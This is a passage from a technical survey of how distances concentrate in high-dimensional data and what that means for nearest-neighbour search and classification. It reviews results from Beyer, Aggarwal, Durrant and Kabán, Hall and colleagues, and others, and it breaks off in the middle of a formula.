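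Giannella (2009), in *New Instability Results for High Dimensional Nearest Neighbor Search*, worked out how fast the number of points n can grow with the dimension d before distance contrast stops vanishing. For data that fill the unit cube without very sharp peaks in density, contrast still vanishes if n grows more slowly than every exponential function of d. Once n exceeds (4(1 + ε))^d, contrast no longer vanishes for a large set of queries. Even with ε close to zero, this threshold is about a million points at d = 10, a trillion at d = 20 and 10⁶⁰² at d = 1,000.

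For Gaussian data, Giannella had only a preliminary result, for a query at the mean. It assumes that the number of eigenvalues of Σ that stay away from zero grows faster than n, which is not quite enough to guarantee a loss of contrast. If one direction has variance d and all others have variance 1, every eigenvalue stays away from zero, but the effective dimension stays near 4 and distance contrast remains. By Chebyshev's inequality, it is enough for the effective dimension to grow faster than n. Giannella returned to the Gaussian case in *Instability results for Euclidean distance, nearest neighbor search* (2021).

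### Which data meet the condition

Independent features with a common distribution meet the condition if enough of their moments are finite. Beyer and colleagues called this case a sanity check, since the law of large numbers already covers it. Their other examples show how dependent and unequal the features can be while the theorem still applies.

In one example, each feature equals half the previous feature plus independent uniform noise between 0 and √i, where i is the feature's position. All pairs of features are correlated, and the variances keep growing. The condition still holds because the correlation between two features falls quickly toward zero as their positions get farther apart.

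In another example, the i-th feature is an independent Gaussian with variance 1/i. The total variance grows without limit, like the logarithm of d, while the sum of the squared variances stays below 1.65. The first few features therefore eventually stop dominating the distance, and contrast disappears. This happens very slowly, with an effective dimension of 34 at d = 1,000 and only 126 at d = 1,000,000. The example is close to the boundary between losing and keeping contrast. With variances of 1/i² instead, the effective dimension would never exceed 2.5, and contrast would survive.

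The condition also holds for points spread evenly over the surface of a cube, where the distribution of each feature changes with d.

Distances do not concentrate when all the features are identical. The data then lie on a diagonal line, and each added feature stretches all distances by the same factor. For Gaussian data, the relative variance of the squared distance stays at 2 for any number of features d, compared with 2/d when the features are independent.

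Beyer and colleagues also doubted that a low fractal dimension, a measure of how fully data fill a space, guarantees useful neighbours. The corners of a d-dimensional cube have a fractal dimension of zero because they are a finite set of points. Yet neighbours are less useful in a sample of corners than among points drawn uniformly from the whole cube, unless the sample contains nearly all 2^d corners.

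### How soon contrast disappears

The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so Beyer and colleagues ran simulations. They generated data sets of a million points and averaged D_max/D_min over 1,000 queries. With independent uniform features, the ratio was around 10⁷ for one feature, six orders of magnitude lower for ten, and only 4 for 20. The chain of correlated features gave almost the same curve. Data generated on a two-dimensional plane kept the high contrast of one- or two-dimensional data, however many features described them.

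From these results they concluded that the distinction between near and far can blur with as few as 10 to 15 features. The simulations show that most of the contrast familiar from two or three dimensions is gone at that number of features, although a ratio of 4, or even 10, is still far from the theorem's limit of 1.

For real data, Beyer and colleagues used a database of about 13,500 images. They described each image by a 256-bin colour histogram and reduced the histograms to 64 features with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of largest variance. For 15% of queries, at least half of the database lay within three times the distance to the nearest image. For 50% of queries, at least half lay within three times the distance to the tenth-nearest image. They called the neighbours only "perhaps" meaningful, because the histograms were a rough measure of visual similarity.

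They were firmer in advising database researchers to compare index structures with a plain scan, which published work rarely did. The reported figures suggested to them that a scan would usually have been faster. Assuming that reading pages in order takes 15% as long as fetching them at random, a scan was faster than two well-known structures, the SS-tree and the R*-tree, in every case with ten features.

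### The exception for clustered data

Beyer and colleagues recognised that nearest neighbours can still be meaningful in high dimension if the data form tight clusters and the query falls inside one of them. The points of that cluster are then clearly closer to the query than the rest. Distances within the cluster are again nearly equal, so the useful answer is the whole cluster. If the query falls outside every cluster, the theorem also applies to the choice of cluster, and no cluster is clearly the closest.

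This exception describes classification in its easiest form, with one cluster per class. In the running example's model, we can work out how large the mean shift δ has to be. Two random samples come from the same class half the time. Their squared distance has mean 2d + δ²/2 and variance

8d + 4δ² + δ⁴/4,

where the last term reflects whether the two classes match. After division by the squared mean, that term survives as d grows only if δ² grows at least in proportion to d. In other words, δ has to grow like √d.

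With δ = 4 and d = 1,000, the shift between classes raises the relative variance only from 0.00200 to 0.00202. δ has to be about 20 for samples of the other class to be typically 10% farther away, and at that separation the best classifier would practically never make a mistake. The exception therefore covers only very easy problems. Same-class samples become reliably closer at a much smaller shift, of order d^(1/4), although the contrast still vanishes.

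### Changing the exponent

If Euclidean distance loses contrast, another distance might keep it. The usual candidates form a family,

(Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

in which p = 2 gives Euclidean distance and p = 1 gives Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute differences. A larger p puts more weight on the features that differ most.

The effect of p follows from the same kind of sum as before. Suppose the terms |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p are independent, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their sum is about dμ, with a standard deviation of σ√d. Taking the p-th root divides the relative spread by p, so the distance is typically (dμ)^(1/p) and has a relative spread of

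σ / (pμ√d).

Multiplying the two shows that the absolute spread grows or shrinks like d^(1/p − 1/2).

*What is the nearest neighbor in high dimensional spaces?* (Hinneburg, Aggarwal and Keim, 2000) studied how the absolute gap between the farthest and nearest points changes with the number of dimensions, d, under different Lp distances. The gap grows like √d for Manhattan distance (p = 1), stays roughly constant for Euclidean distance (p = 2) and shrinks to zero for p of 3 or more. Hinneburg and colleagues concluded that nearest neighbours are meaningless for the higher exponents. But the absolute gap is hard to interpret because the distances also grow at different rates for different p. Relative to the typical distance, the gap shrinks like 1/√d for every p.

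In *On the Surprising Behavior of Distance Metrics in High Dimensional Space* (2001), Aggarwal, Hinneburg and Keim studied the relative gap, which they called relative contrast. For uniform data measured from a corner of the cube, σ/(pμ) equals 1/√(2p + 1), so a smaller exponent p gives more contrast. In simulations with ten uniform points, Manhattan distance had higher contrast than Euclidean distance in 85% of trials with two features and 98% of trials with 100. These results led them to try fractional distances, with p below 1. Fractional distances break the triangle inequality, so a detour through a third point can be shorter than the direct route.

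They tested the idea on labelled data by counting how many of each sample's nearest neighbours had the same class. These are the totals for three of their five data sets:

| data set | p = 0.1 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 998 | 683 | 405 | 272 | 140 |
| Breast cancer | 5,299 | 5,196 | 5,052 | 4,172 | 3,021 |
| Ionosphere | 2,954 | 2,839 | 2,430 | 1,836 | 1,884 |

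Smaller exponents clearly did better here, but a clustering experiment is less convincing. On six well-separated clusters with 20 features, k-means reached about 99% accuracy with p = 0.3 and 89% with p = 2. In the Euclidean (p = 2) result that Aggarwal and colleagues printed, one of the six cluster centres covers two clusters and two others split a third cluster, which can happen with any distance if k-means starts from an unlucky position.

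### Why more contrast need not help

*The Concentration of Fractional Distances* (François, Wertz and Verleysen, 2007) derived the formula σ/(pμ√d) for general distributions and showed that smaller exponents do not always give more contrast. In its counterexample, the features cluster around −1 and +1, and exponents between 8 and 30 give a larger relative spread than fractional exponents.

Unlike for uniform data, σ/(pμ) for Gaussian data is smallest at p = 2, because coordinate differences are also Gaussian and the root mean square is the most precise estimate of a Gaussian's scale. Euclidean distance therefore has the least contrast of the Lp distances.

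It is also the best of them at separating the classes when the shift is spread evenly over many features. A shift of a in one feature raises the average of |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p by a fraction of about pa²/4. Adding up these increases over the features and dividing by σ√d puts mixed pairs δ²μp/(4σ√d) standard deviations farther apart than same-class pairs. This gap is inversely proportional to σ/(pμ), so an exponent that increases contrast reduces the gap. The last column lists the gap for the running example at d = 1,000.

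| p | σ/(pμ), uniform data from a corner | σ/(pμ), Gaussian pair | class gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.82 | 0.15 |

Something similar happens in real data. On the breast-cancer data that Aggarwal and colleagues had used, François and colleagues found consistently higher contrast with large exponents than with fractional ones. But the table of class matches shows that neighbours belonged to the same class less often with large exponents.

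François and colleagues attribute the success of fractional distances to the type of noise. If every feature has Gaussian noise of equal size, the Euclidean nearest neighbour is the most likely match. If the noise is instead large in a few features and almost absent from the rest, squaring the differences lets those few features dominate the distance, and a small exponent reduces their influence.

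They illustrated this with 600 photographs of 200 people, in which they had randomly turned some pixels black or white. For each photograph, they checked which exponents retrieved another picture of the same person. The exponent 1/2 performed best over the whole set and in 86 of 100 repetitions that used ten queries each. They recommended choosing p by how well it reflects similarity in the application, ignoring contrast.

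Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, proved that for broad classes of distributions, concentration is exponentially strong, with bounds that hold uniformly over all p between 0 and 1. This is another reason not to expect small exponents to prevent concentration.

Hinneburg and colleagues had also proposed choosing features separately for each query. Their algorithm looks for a small set in which the distances from the query form a near group and a far group. On e-mails labelled as spam or not, this raised the share of neighbours with the right class from 0.77 to 0.85 for one class and from 0.64 to 0.79 for the other, averaged over 20 queries. But the search has a weakness in high dimension. In a test, the two groups were hard to see once two irrelevant features had replaced relevant ones, leaving little to guide the search towards the right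 combination.

### Correlated features and the converse theorem

Many real data sets have far more contrast than expected from their number of features. François and colleagues showed why by shuffling each feature separately across the samples, which preserves the distribution of every feature but destroys the relationships between them. Their data sets, which included infrared spectra and sound recordings, had between 34 and more than 8,000 features. Shuffling reduced the relative spread of distances to nearly that of independent uniform data with the same number of features, whereas the original spread resembled that of a data set with only about a twentieth as many. They concluded that concentration depends on the intrinsic dimension, which is loosely the number of independent ways in which the data vary. The effective dimension is one possible measure of it.

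Beyer and colleagues had shown that distance contrast vanishes as dimension grows if the relative variance of the distances goes to zero. In *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful* (2009), Durrant and Kabán proved a converse, that the relative variance must go to zero if contrast vanishes. Data whose relative variance stays above zero therefore keep some contrast at any dimension.

The argument assumes there are enough points for the mean of D^p to lie between its smallest and largest observed values. Each observed D^p divided by the mean then lies between (D_min/D_max)^p and (D_max/D_min)^p. If both bounds approach 1, this ratio does too.

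The result can fail without this assumption. Suppose each distance is 1 + √d with probability 1/d and 1 otherwise. As d grows, the relative variance approaches 1, but a fixed number of points will almost certainly all lie at distance 1. The mean is then slightly above every observed distance, which the assumption rules out. The last step of the proof, from ratios near 1 to a vanishing variance, also needs a limit on how much rare, very large distances add to the variance, and Gaussian data satisfy this condition.

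Durrant and Kabán then looked for realistic data that keep their contrast, and found them in linear latent-variable models. Each feature is a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus independent noise. The activity of many genes might rise and fall together, for example, because one underlying process drives them all. With a single factor y, weights aᵢ and noise variances sᵢ², the relative variance of the squared length approaches

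Var(y²) / (E[y²] + Σsᵢ²/Σaᵢ²)².

If y is standard Gaussian and all the weights and noise variances are 1, this is 2/(1 + 1)² = 0.5 for large d. The covariance matrix has one eigenvalue of d + 1 and d − 1 eigenvalues of 1, so the effective dimension is about 4.

Adding features that contain only noise brings concentration back. With 1,000 features in total, the effective dimension is 4 if all of them contain the factor, 9 if half do, 108 if 100 do and 911 if ten do. Contrast persists as d grows only if the number of features that contain the factor grows in proportion to d.

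Durrant and Kabán also argued that contrast can survive with any number of hidden factors. In their simulation, distances did not concentrate as the numbers of independent factors and features grew together, up to 1,000 each. But they drew all the weights between 0 and 3, so an increase in any factor raised every feature. About three-quarters of the variance then lies along a single direction, and the effective dimension stays below 2. When they made the weight vectors of different factors perpendicular, contrast fell as factors were added. The number of factors is therefore a poor guide to contrast, but the effective dimension accounts for both results.

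They then compared gene-expression data with text. The data set for adenocarcinoma, a cancer that starts in gland cells, had 9,857 genes. For every sample in it, the squared distance to at least half of the others was no more than 1.67 times the squared distance to the nearest neighbour (1.29 times in plain distance). For brain tumours, with 5,597 genes, the factor for squared distances was 2.33. Both data sets were hard to classify. Another researcher had called the adenocarcinoma data "anti-learnable", and nearest-neighbour classification of the brain tumours had an error rate of about 30%. The error rate was 3.8% for a leukaemia data set with slightly more contrast. Distances were much more spread out in four text collections, which had between 4,563 and 13,649 words as features.

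Durrant and Kabán took this as a sign that concentration, more than the number of features, makes data hard to analyse. The pattern fits, but the data sets also differed in sample size, and contrast rises with the number of points. The adenocarcinoma set had 25 samples, while the largest text collection had 1,740. The classes may also have been less distinct in the harder data sets.

### Distances without labels

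None of these theorems involves class labels. Shuffling the labels of a data set changes none of its distances, so the relative variance and the contrast also stay the same. But a nearest-neighbour classifier that was nearly always right before the shuffle would do no better than guessing after it.

In the one-factor model, the same relative variance can occur with very different classification accuracies. With 1,000 features and a mean shift of length 4, the best possible accuracy is 97.7% if the shift is perpendicular to the factor's direction, but 52.5% if it lies along that direction, where the standard deviation is about 32. The relative variance is about 0.5 in both cases.

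A nearest-neighbour classifier uses only the order of the distances. At d = 1,000 with 1,000 points, the farthest point in the query's class is about 13% farther away than the nearest. Raising every distance to the 20th power would make the farthest about 12 times as far away as the nearest, without changing any sample's neighbours. Contrast matters more when the distances contain errors or the search is approximate. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) study whether a small change to a query radically alters its neighbours in modern vector databases.

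Durrant and Kabán suggested selecting features to maximise the relative variance, but this can remove the features that distinguish the classes. Suppose 900 features share a factor unrelated to class, while the other 100 are independent and each have class means 0.4 standard deviations apart. Dropping those 100 raises the relative variance from 0.45 to 0.50 but lowers the best possible accuracy from 97.7% to 50%.

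## 2005 to 2009: how large a mean shift nearest neighbours need

Nearest-neighbour accuracy depends on how large the mean shift is relative to the random variation among distances. Between 2005 and 2009, the statistician Peter Hall and several co-authors worked out this comparison for the fixed-sample regime, in which the number of features d grows while the number of training samples stays the same. They had in mind problems with one to ten training samples per class and hundreds or thousands of features.

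### Two classes as one rigid shape

A few samples from a single class lie close to the corners of a regular simplex. Hall, Marron and Neeman extended this result to two classes whose noise may differ in size. Let σ² and τ² be the average noise variance per feature in class 0 and class 1, and let μ² be the average squared mean shift per feature, so that δ² = μ²d. For large d, the distances are approximately

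- √(2σ²d) between two samples of class 0,
- √(2τ²d) between two samples of class 1,
- √((σ² + τ² + μ²)d) between samples of different classes.

Two samples from class 0 and one from class 1 form an isosceles triangle, with the class 0 pair at its base. Two samples from each class form a tetrahedron in which the four edges between the classes are equally long.

A query adds one more corner to this shape. If σ = τ and μ stays above zero, the query is equally far from every sample of its own class and farther from every sample of the other class, so a nearest-neighbour classifier labels it correctly. In the running example, μ² = 16/d, which goes to zero as d grows, so the predicted label depends on small fluctuations around the limiting shape.

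The original derivation treats the features as a time series in which distant features are nearly independent, but genes have no natural order. Ahn, Marron and colleagues (2007), in *The high-dimension, low-sample-size geometric representation holds under mild conditions*, reached an equivalent result with weaker assumptions. Jung and Marron (2009), in *PCA consistency in high dimension, low sample size context*, restate the main condition as the effective dimension growing without limit, which is also the condition under which Gaussian data lose their distance contrast. A single direction with variance d violates this condition, but one with variance √d is harmless, since at d = 1,000 it only lowers the effective dimension to about 530.

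For data that are not Gaussian, this condition is not enough. Jung and Marron give a counterexample by the statistician John Kent, in which a coin toss for each sample sets the standard deviation of all its features to one of two values, say 1 or 2. The features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the effective dimension is d. But at d = 1,000 a sample has a length of about 32 or 63, depending on the toss, and two samples are about 45, 71 or 89 apart. *Principal component analysis based clustering for high-dimension, low-sample-size data* (2015) cites an extra condition, due to Yata and Aoshima, that excludes such cases. It requires the variance of a sample's squared distance from the mean to become negligible relative to (trace Σ)² as d grows. In the example above, the ratio stays at 0.36. For Gaussian data it equals 2 divided by the effective dimension, so the extra condition adds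 no further restriction.

### One training sample per class

The fluctuations are easiest to work out with a single training sample per class. Let X be the sample from class 0 and Y the sample from class 1, and let the query Z come from class 1. Placing the origin at the mean of class 0 gives X = A, Y = Δ + B and Z = Δ + C, where A, B and C are independent vectors of standard Gaussian noise. The nearest-neighbour classifier is right when the difference

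D = ‖X − Z‖² − ‖Y − Z‖²

is positive. Expanding the squares gives

D = δ² + 2⟨Δ, C − A⟩ + ‖A‖² − ‖B‖² − 2⟨A − B, C⟩.

- Every term except δ² averages to zero, so D has mean δ².
- The term 2⟨Δ, C − A⟩ has variance 4 × 2δ² = 8δ².
- The difference ‖A‖² − ‖B‖² has variance 2d + 2d = 4d.
- The term 2⟨A − B, C⟩ has variance 4 × 2d = 8d.

These terms are uncorrelated, so D has variance 12d + 8δ². Treating D as normal gives

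accuracy ≈ Φ( δ² / √(12d + 8δ²) ).

For δ = 4, accuracy is about 67% at d = 100, 56% at d = 1,000 and 52% at d = 10,000, while the best possible accuracy stays at 97.7%.

The squared length of the query's noise, ‖C‖², is part of both distances, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Two unrelated pairs of samples share no such term, so the variance of the difference is 16d + 8δ². This is why comparing a random same-class pair with a random mixed pair gave 55% at d = 1,000 rather than 56%.

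The variance of D also depends on the shape of the noise. Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh (2008) derived this variance for general distributions in *Theoretical measures of relative performance of classifiers for high dimensional data*. For symmetric noise with unit variance and fourth moment κ, it is 2(κ + 3)d + 8δ². Gaussian noise has κ = 3, which gives the 12d above. Laplace noise has heavier tails, with κ = 6, which gives 18d and lowers the accuracy at d = 1,000 to 55%.

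### The d^(1/4) boundary

Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh then considered distance-based rules that choose the closer class whenever every training sample of that class is closer to the query than every sample of the other. By their account, these include k-nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and distance-weighted discrimination, a linear method designed for data with few samples and many features. They proved that, in the fixed-sample regime, the accuracy of every such rule tends to 100% if and only if δ grows faster than d^(1/4), meaning that d/δ⁴ goes to zero.

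The proof compares each training sample of one class with each of the other. With n samples per class, this gives n² differences like D, each with mean δ² and, near the boundary, a standard deviation of order √d. If δ² grows faster than √d, all the differences are positive with probability approaching 1, and the rule chooses correctly. If δ² doesn't grow faster than √d, there is always some probability that all the differences are negative, in which case the rule chooses wrongly. A fixed n affects how often this happens but does not move the boundary.

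Whether additional features help therefore depends on how δ² grows relative to √d. The table gives the accuracy with one training sample per class for three ways the shift can grow, each with δ = 4 at d = 100.

| d | δ fixed at 4 | δ² = 1.6√d | each feature shifts by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| 100 | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 56% | 68% | 92% |
| 10,000 | 52% | 68% | over 99.99% |

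If every feature shifts by the same amount, δ² is proportional to d, and classification gets easier as d grows. If δ is fixed, each added feature adds only noise to the comparison. In the middle column, δ grows in proportion to d^(1/4), and the accuracy barely changes.

The best classifier reaches 97.7% accuracy with a mean shift of δ = 4. To match that, a nearest-neighbour classifier with one training sample per class needs δ = 9.3 in 100 dimensions, 15 in 1,000 and 27 in 10,000.

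### Thresholding when few features differ

If only a few features carry the shift, a rule that uses this fact can do better than Euclidean distance. Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh set every value below a threshold t to zero before computing distances. In *Robust nearest-neighbor methods for classifying high-dimensional data*, Chan and Hall (2009) replaced each value with 1 if it exceeds t and with 0 otherwise, so that outliers cannot dominate the distance. The basic version of both methods is designed to detect features whose mean is higher in one particular class.

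In the running example, suppose the whole shift of 4 is in one of the 1,000 features and the threshold t is 3.5. Each noise feature exceeds the threshold with probability 0.00023, so an average of 0.23 of the 999 noise features exceed it per sample. In class 1, the shifted feature exceeds it 69% of the time. With one training sample per class and ties broken by a coin toss, the zero-one distance gives an accuracy of about 69%, compared with 56% without the threshold. But if all 1,000 features shift by 0.126 each, the same threshold removes almost all the information and accuracy drops to about 50%.

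Suppose d^(1−β) features each shift by √(2s ln d), where β is between 1/2 and 1 and s is between 0 and 1. The largest of d standard Gaussian noise values is about √(2 ln d), so the shifts are smaller than the most extreme noise. Up to a logarithmic factor, δ² is d^(1−β), which is smaller than √d, so the ordinary distance-based rules fail. With a well-chosen threshold, they succeed if β is below (1 + s)/2. For s = 1/2 and a million features, the threshold lowers the number of shifted features needed from the order of 1,000 to the order of 32.

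For Gaussian data with one training sample per class, a method called higher criticism can detect even sparser shifts. It compares the number of features that look statistically significant with the number expected by chance. Hall, Pittelkow and Ghosh simulated a million features with ten training samples per class. When about 63 features shifted by 3.7 standard deviations, a thresholded nearest-neighbour rule correctly labelled 80% of queries from the shifted class, and higher criticism correctly labelled 99.4%. A single nearest neighbour without a threshold would correctly label about 67%.

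However, higher criticism needs good information about the noise distribution and works best when the features are nearly independent. On real gene-expression data it generally did worse than thresholded nearest neighbours, possibly because the noise had heavy tails.

The threshold t is difficult to choose when the shift is too small to estimate. Chan and Hall raise t until the difference between the two zero-one distances is large compared with an estimate of its standard deviation. This works even with one sample per class, when cross-validation is impossible.

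They tested the rule on 3,226 gene-expression levels from 15 breast cancer patients, seven with a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and eight with one in BRCA2. Each patient was classified using the other 14. An ordinary nearest-neighbour rule got 11 right, and the thresholded rule got all 15. The thresholded rule contains a constant, and it got all 15 right for values between 0.35 and 0.5. In simulations, the best value ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. With only 15 patients, there were no separate data for choosing the constant, so the perfect score is probably optimistic. In the simulations, the thresholded rule always did better when the noise had sufficiently heavy tails or the features were strongly dependent. With independent Gaussian features, the ordinary rule did better when β was below about 0.65.

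### One neighbour, many neighbours and the number of samples

Although n does not affect the d^(1/4) boundary, it does affect accuracy at a given d. For a single nearest neighbour the effect is small. For a fixed query, the squared distances to samples of its own class are independent, with variance 2d + 4‖C‖², or about 6d. The squared distances to the other class have nearly the same distribution, but their mean is δ² higher on average.

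The nearest of all 2n samples lies in the lower tail, say t standard deviations below the average. For a normal distribution with standard deviation √(6d), moving the centre up by a small amount δ² lowers the density at that point by a factor of about exp(tδ²/√(6d)). This factor is the odds that a sample found there belongs to the query's class, so

log-odds of a correct label ≈ δ² t / √(6d).

For large n, t grows like √(2 ln n), so the log-odds grow like δ²√(2 ln n)/√(6d), and doubling them requires raising n to n⁴. For moderate n, t is smaller than √(2 ln n); its value is about 1.9 for ten samples per class and 3.4 for 1,000. The results below give the accuracy of the single-nearest-neighbour rule in the running example at d = 1,000, averaged over queries, and the accuracy of two rules that use more of the data.

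| samples per class, n | one neighbour | vote over half of all samples | nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 64% | 71% |
| 100 | 64% | 84% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 96% | 97% |

Even a million samples per class would raise the accuracy of one neighbour only to about 72%.

Voting makes much better use of the data. The label of each near neighbour is only a little more reliable than a coin toss, but for a given query the errors of different training samples are nearly independent, and a vote averages them out. With 1,000 samples per class, a vote over the 31 nearest is right about 88% of the time. The vote in the table includes half of all the training samples, so it depends little on the query's immediate surroundings. It does well because each class is a single round cloud. If a class consisted of several separate clusters, such a large vote could mix them up.

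When the best classifier is nearly perfect, a large vote becomes reliable once the mean shift δ is big enough to make nδ⁴ large compared with d. For one neighbour, (ln n)δ⁴ must be large compared with d. Chan and Hall saw little point in using more than one neighbour in the studies they discuss, because n is so small. In the running example, voting gains only four percentage points at n = 10, which fits their view.

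A simulation by Hall, Marron and Neeman shows the same gap in accuracy between rules. With 25 training samples per class and class means 4.4 apart in one feature, they increased d from 10 to 1,600. The error rates of the support vector machine, distance-weighted discrimination and the nearest-centroid classifier rose and became almost equal, while the nearest-neighbour classifier did substantially worse. At d = 1,600, the approximations used here give an accuracy of about 79% for the nearest centroid and 61% for the nearest neighbour. All four rules do poorly when δ stays fixed as d grows, but their accuracies at a given d can differ widely.

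A one-nearest-neighbour classifier approaches its limiting accuracy very slowly when there are many features, even under favourable conditions. In *Asymptotic slowing down of the nearest-neighbor classifier*, Snapp, Psaltis and Venkatesh showed that, for smooth densities that stay above zero throughout a region, the gap between the error rate with M training samples and its limit shrinks like M^(−2/d), where d is the number of features. This is faster than the usual bound, but halving the gap at d = 1,000 still takes about 10¹⁵⁰ times as much data. Their proof does not cover Gaussian classes, but the error rates followed the same power law when they simulated two Gaussians with means two standard deviations apart, using one to five features and up to 200 training samples.

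### When one class is more spread out

So far, both classes have had equally large noise. If they do not, nearest neighbours can fail even when the mean shift is well above the d^(1/4) boundary. Suppose class 0 is more spread out, so that σ² is larger than τ². A query from class 0 has a squared distance of about 2σ²d to its own class and (σ² + τ² + μ²)d to the other. It is closer to its own class only if

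μ² > σ² − τ².

Otherwise, as d grows, the nearest-neighbour classifier assigns every query to class 1, the tighter class. It therefore misclassifies all of class 0, and its overall accuracy is 50%.

In the running example at d = 1,000, the shift adds 16 to the squared distance, or 0.016 per feature. If the noise variances differ by more than 1.6%, a query from the wider class is on average closer to the wrong class. With a 10% difference and one training sample per class, the classifier correctly labels about 24% of queries from the wider class and 85% from the tighter class. At d = 10,000, the figures are 0.4% and 99.8%.

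At d = 10,000, samples of the wider class have a squared distance from their mean of about 11,000, compared with 10,000 for the tighter class, with standard deviations near 150. A rule given the class means and variances could label more than 99.9% of queries correctly from this distance alone. The nearest-neighbour classifier fails because the tighter class occupies the centre of the data, so its samples tend to be the closest to queries from either class.

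The corresponding condition for the nearest-centroid classifier and the support vector machine, with n samples per class, is μ² > (σ² − τ²)/n. Averaging the training samples removes most of their noise, so more data reduces the bias. Hall, Marron and Neeman tested both conditions with σ² = 20, τ² = 4 and 16 training samples per class. In theory, the error rate should fall from 50% to zero at μ = 1 for the nearest-centroid classifier and the support vector machine, but only at μ = 4 for the nearest-neighbour classifier. At d = 1,000, the simulated error rates changed sharply near these values.

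Unequal numbers of training samples cause a similar bias, but here the nearest-neighbour classifier does better. The average of a small class is less accurate, and its error adds to its distance from every query. With two samples in one class, five in the other and unit noise in both, the nearest-centroid classifier and the support vector machine assign everything to the larger class in the limit unless μ exceeds 0.55. The nearest-neighbour classifier avoids this for any μ above zero.

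### Corrections for unequal spread

In *Scale adjustments for classifiers in high-dimensional, low sample size settings*, Chan and Hall (2009) corrected distance-based classifiers by estimating each class's spread from the distances between its training samples. For nearest neighbours, the method subtracts half the average squared distance between a class's training samples from each squared distance between the query and that class. A query from class 0 has an adjusted squared distance of 2σ²d − σ²d = σ²d to its own class and (σ² + τ² + μ²)d − τ²d = (σ² + μ²)d to the other. The difference is μ²d whatever the two variances are. The correction needs at least two training samples per class. Chan and Hall found it useful for nearest neighbours generally, but for centroid rules and support vector machines mainly when there are few training samples.

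The correction removes the bias but not the noise. In the example with a 10% difference in variance at d = 10,000, the average difference in squared distance is again δ² = 16, against a standard deviation of more than 350, so classification by one nearest neighbour is still right only slightly more than half the time. The correction also discards the difference in spread between the classes, which in this example would be enough for nearly perfect classification.

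Ghosh, Ghoshal and colleagues (2024), in *On high-dimensional modifications of the nearest neighbor classifier*, proposed replacing squared distances with plain distances, both for the query and for the correction. If the means are equal, the distance between the classes is √((σ² + τ²)d), and the two corrections together subtract (σ + τ)√(d/2). The distance is larger than the total correction unless σ = τ, because the root mean square of two unequal positive numbers exceeds their average. The modified rule can therefore use differences in spread as well as in means.

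They compared the rules on two Gaussian classes, with 25 training samples per class and between 10 and 1,000 features. One class had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every feature. The table shows the results at large d for three choices of the other class.

| other class, per feature | nearest neighbour | Chan and Hall's correction | modified correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| mean 1, standard deviation 1 | works | works | works |
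| mean 1, standard deviation 2 | about 50% errors | works | works |
| mean 0, standard deviation 2 | about 50% errors | about 50% errors | works |

These differences in spread are large. With equal means and standard deviations of 1 and 2, the adjusted distances in the modified rule differ by 3.6 at d = 1,000. With a 10% difference in variance, they differ by only 0.04 even at d = 10,000, which is far smaller than the standard deviation of a single distance, about 1.

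All three rules failed when each class was a mixture of two clusters with different means and spreads. Ghosh and colleagues therefore recorded each sample's smallest distance to each class and applied a nearest-neighbour rule to these two numbers. In the mixture example, the four clusters separated in this two-dimensional space, and the method did very well. On ten benchmark data sets, its error was lower than that of the ordinary nearest-neighbour classifier on five and higher on the other five. The largest improvement was on a gene-expression set with 1,070 features and 14 training samples, where the error fell from 34% to 14%. On a colon-cancer set with 2,000 features, the error rose from 26% to 32%.

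Two classes can also have equal means and equal total variance but differ in which features vary most. Ghosh and colleagues gave one class a variance of 1/2 in the first half of the features and 2 in the second half, and the other class the reverse. The average squared Euclidean distance is then the same within and between classes. The average Manhattan distance is about 5% larger between classes, because it depends on the standard deviation of each coordinate difference. The two-number method classified almost all samples correctly when it used Manhattan distances. Euclidean distance is the better choice when the classes instead differ by a small mean shift spread over many Gaussian features.

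In *Robust Classification of High-Dimensional Data using Data-Adaptive Energy Distance*, Ray Choudhury, Saha and colleagues (2023) made the comparison less sensitive to outliers. They measure the distance between two values of a feature as the share of training samples that lie between them. This share never exceeds 1, so the method works even when the noise has no finite variance. Its error rate approaches zero as the number of features grows if the features are weakly dependent and the average difference between the classes per feature does not shrink to zero. The guarantees of Ghosh and colleagues have a similar requirement. The running example does not meet this requirement, because its shift stays at 4 as the number of features grows.

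When classes differ in their means, the choice between nearest-neighbour and centroid classifiers matters even after correcting for spread. Hall and Pham, in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers*, showed that centroid rules with a scale adjustment are optimal in a sense that nearest-neighbour rules are not. Aoshima and Yata (2013), in *A distance-based, misclassification rate adjusted classifier for multiclass, high-dimensional data*, also adjusted for scale and worked out how many training samples are enough to keep the error rates below a chosen level.

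## 2004 to 2026: what linear classifiers can recover

With few training samples, the direction a linear classifier learns can be far from the true mean shift. Since 2004, statisticians have worked out which assumptions about the correlations, the means or the number of useful features let a classifier learn a better direction. They have also worked out what happens when a classifier fits its training labels exactly.

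### Ignoring the correlations

On data with many features, classification rules that treat the features as independent often outperform rules that estimate the correlations, even though the features are plainly dependent. Bickel and Levina had seen this when classifying image textures, and others had reported it for gene-expression data. To explain it, they compared Fisher's rule with the independence rule, also called naive Bayes, which keeps the estimated variances but sets every estimated covariance to zero.

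They measured each rule by its worst error over a class of Gaussian problems with three properties:

- The Mahalanobis distance between the class means is at least c.
- All eigenvalues of Σ lie between two fixed positive numbers.
- Each class mean μ satisfies a₁μ₁² + a₂μ₂² + … ≤ b², where b is fixed and the weights aⱼ grow without limit.

As d and n grow, the two rules behave very differently. If d/n goes to infinity, the worst-case error of Fisher's rule with the pseudo-inverse goes to 1/2. If (log d)/n goes to zero, the worst-case error of the independence rule goes to

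1 − Φ( c√K / (1 + K) ),

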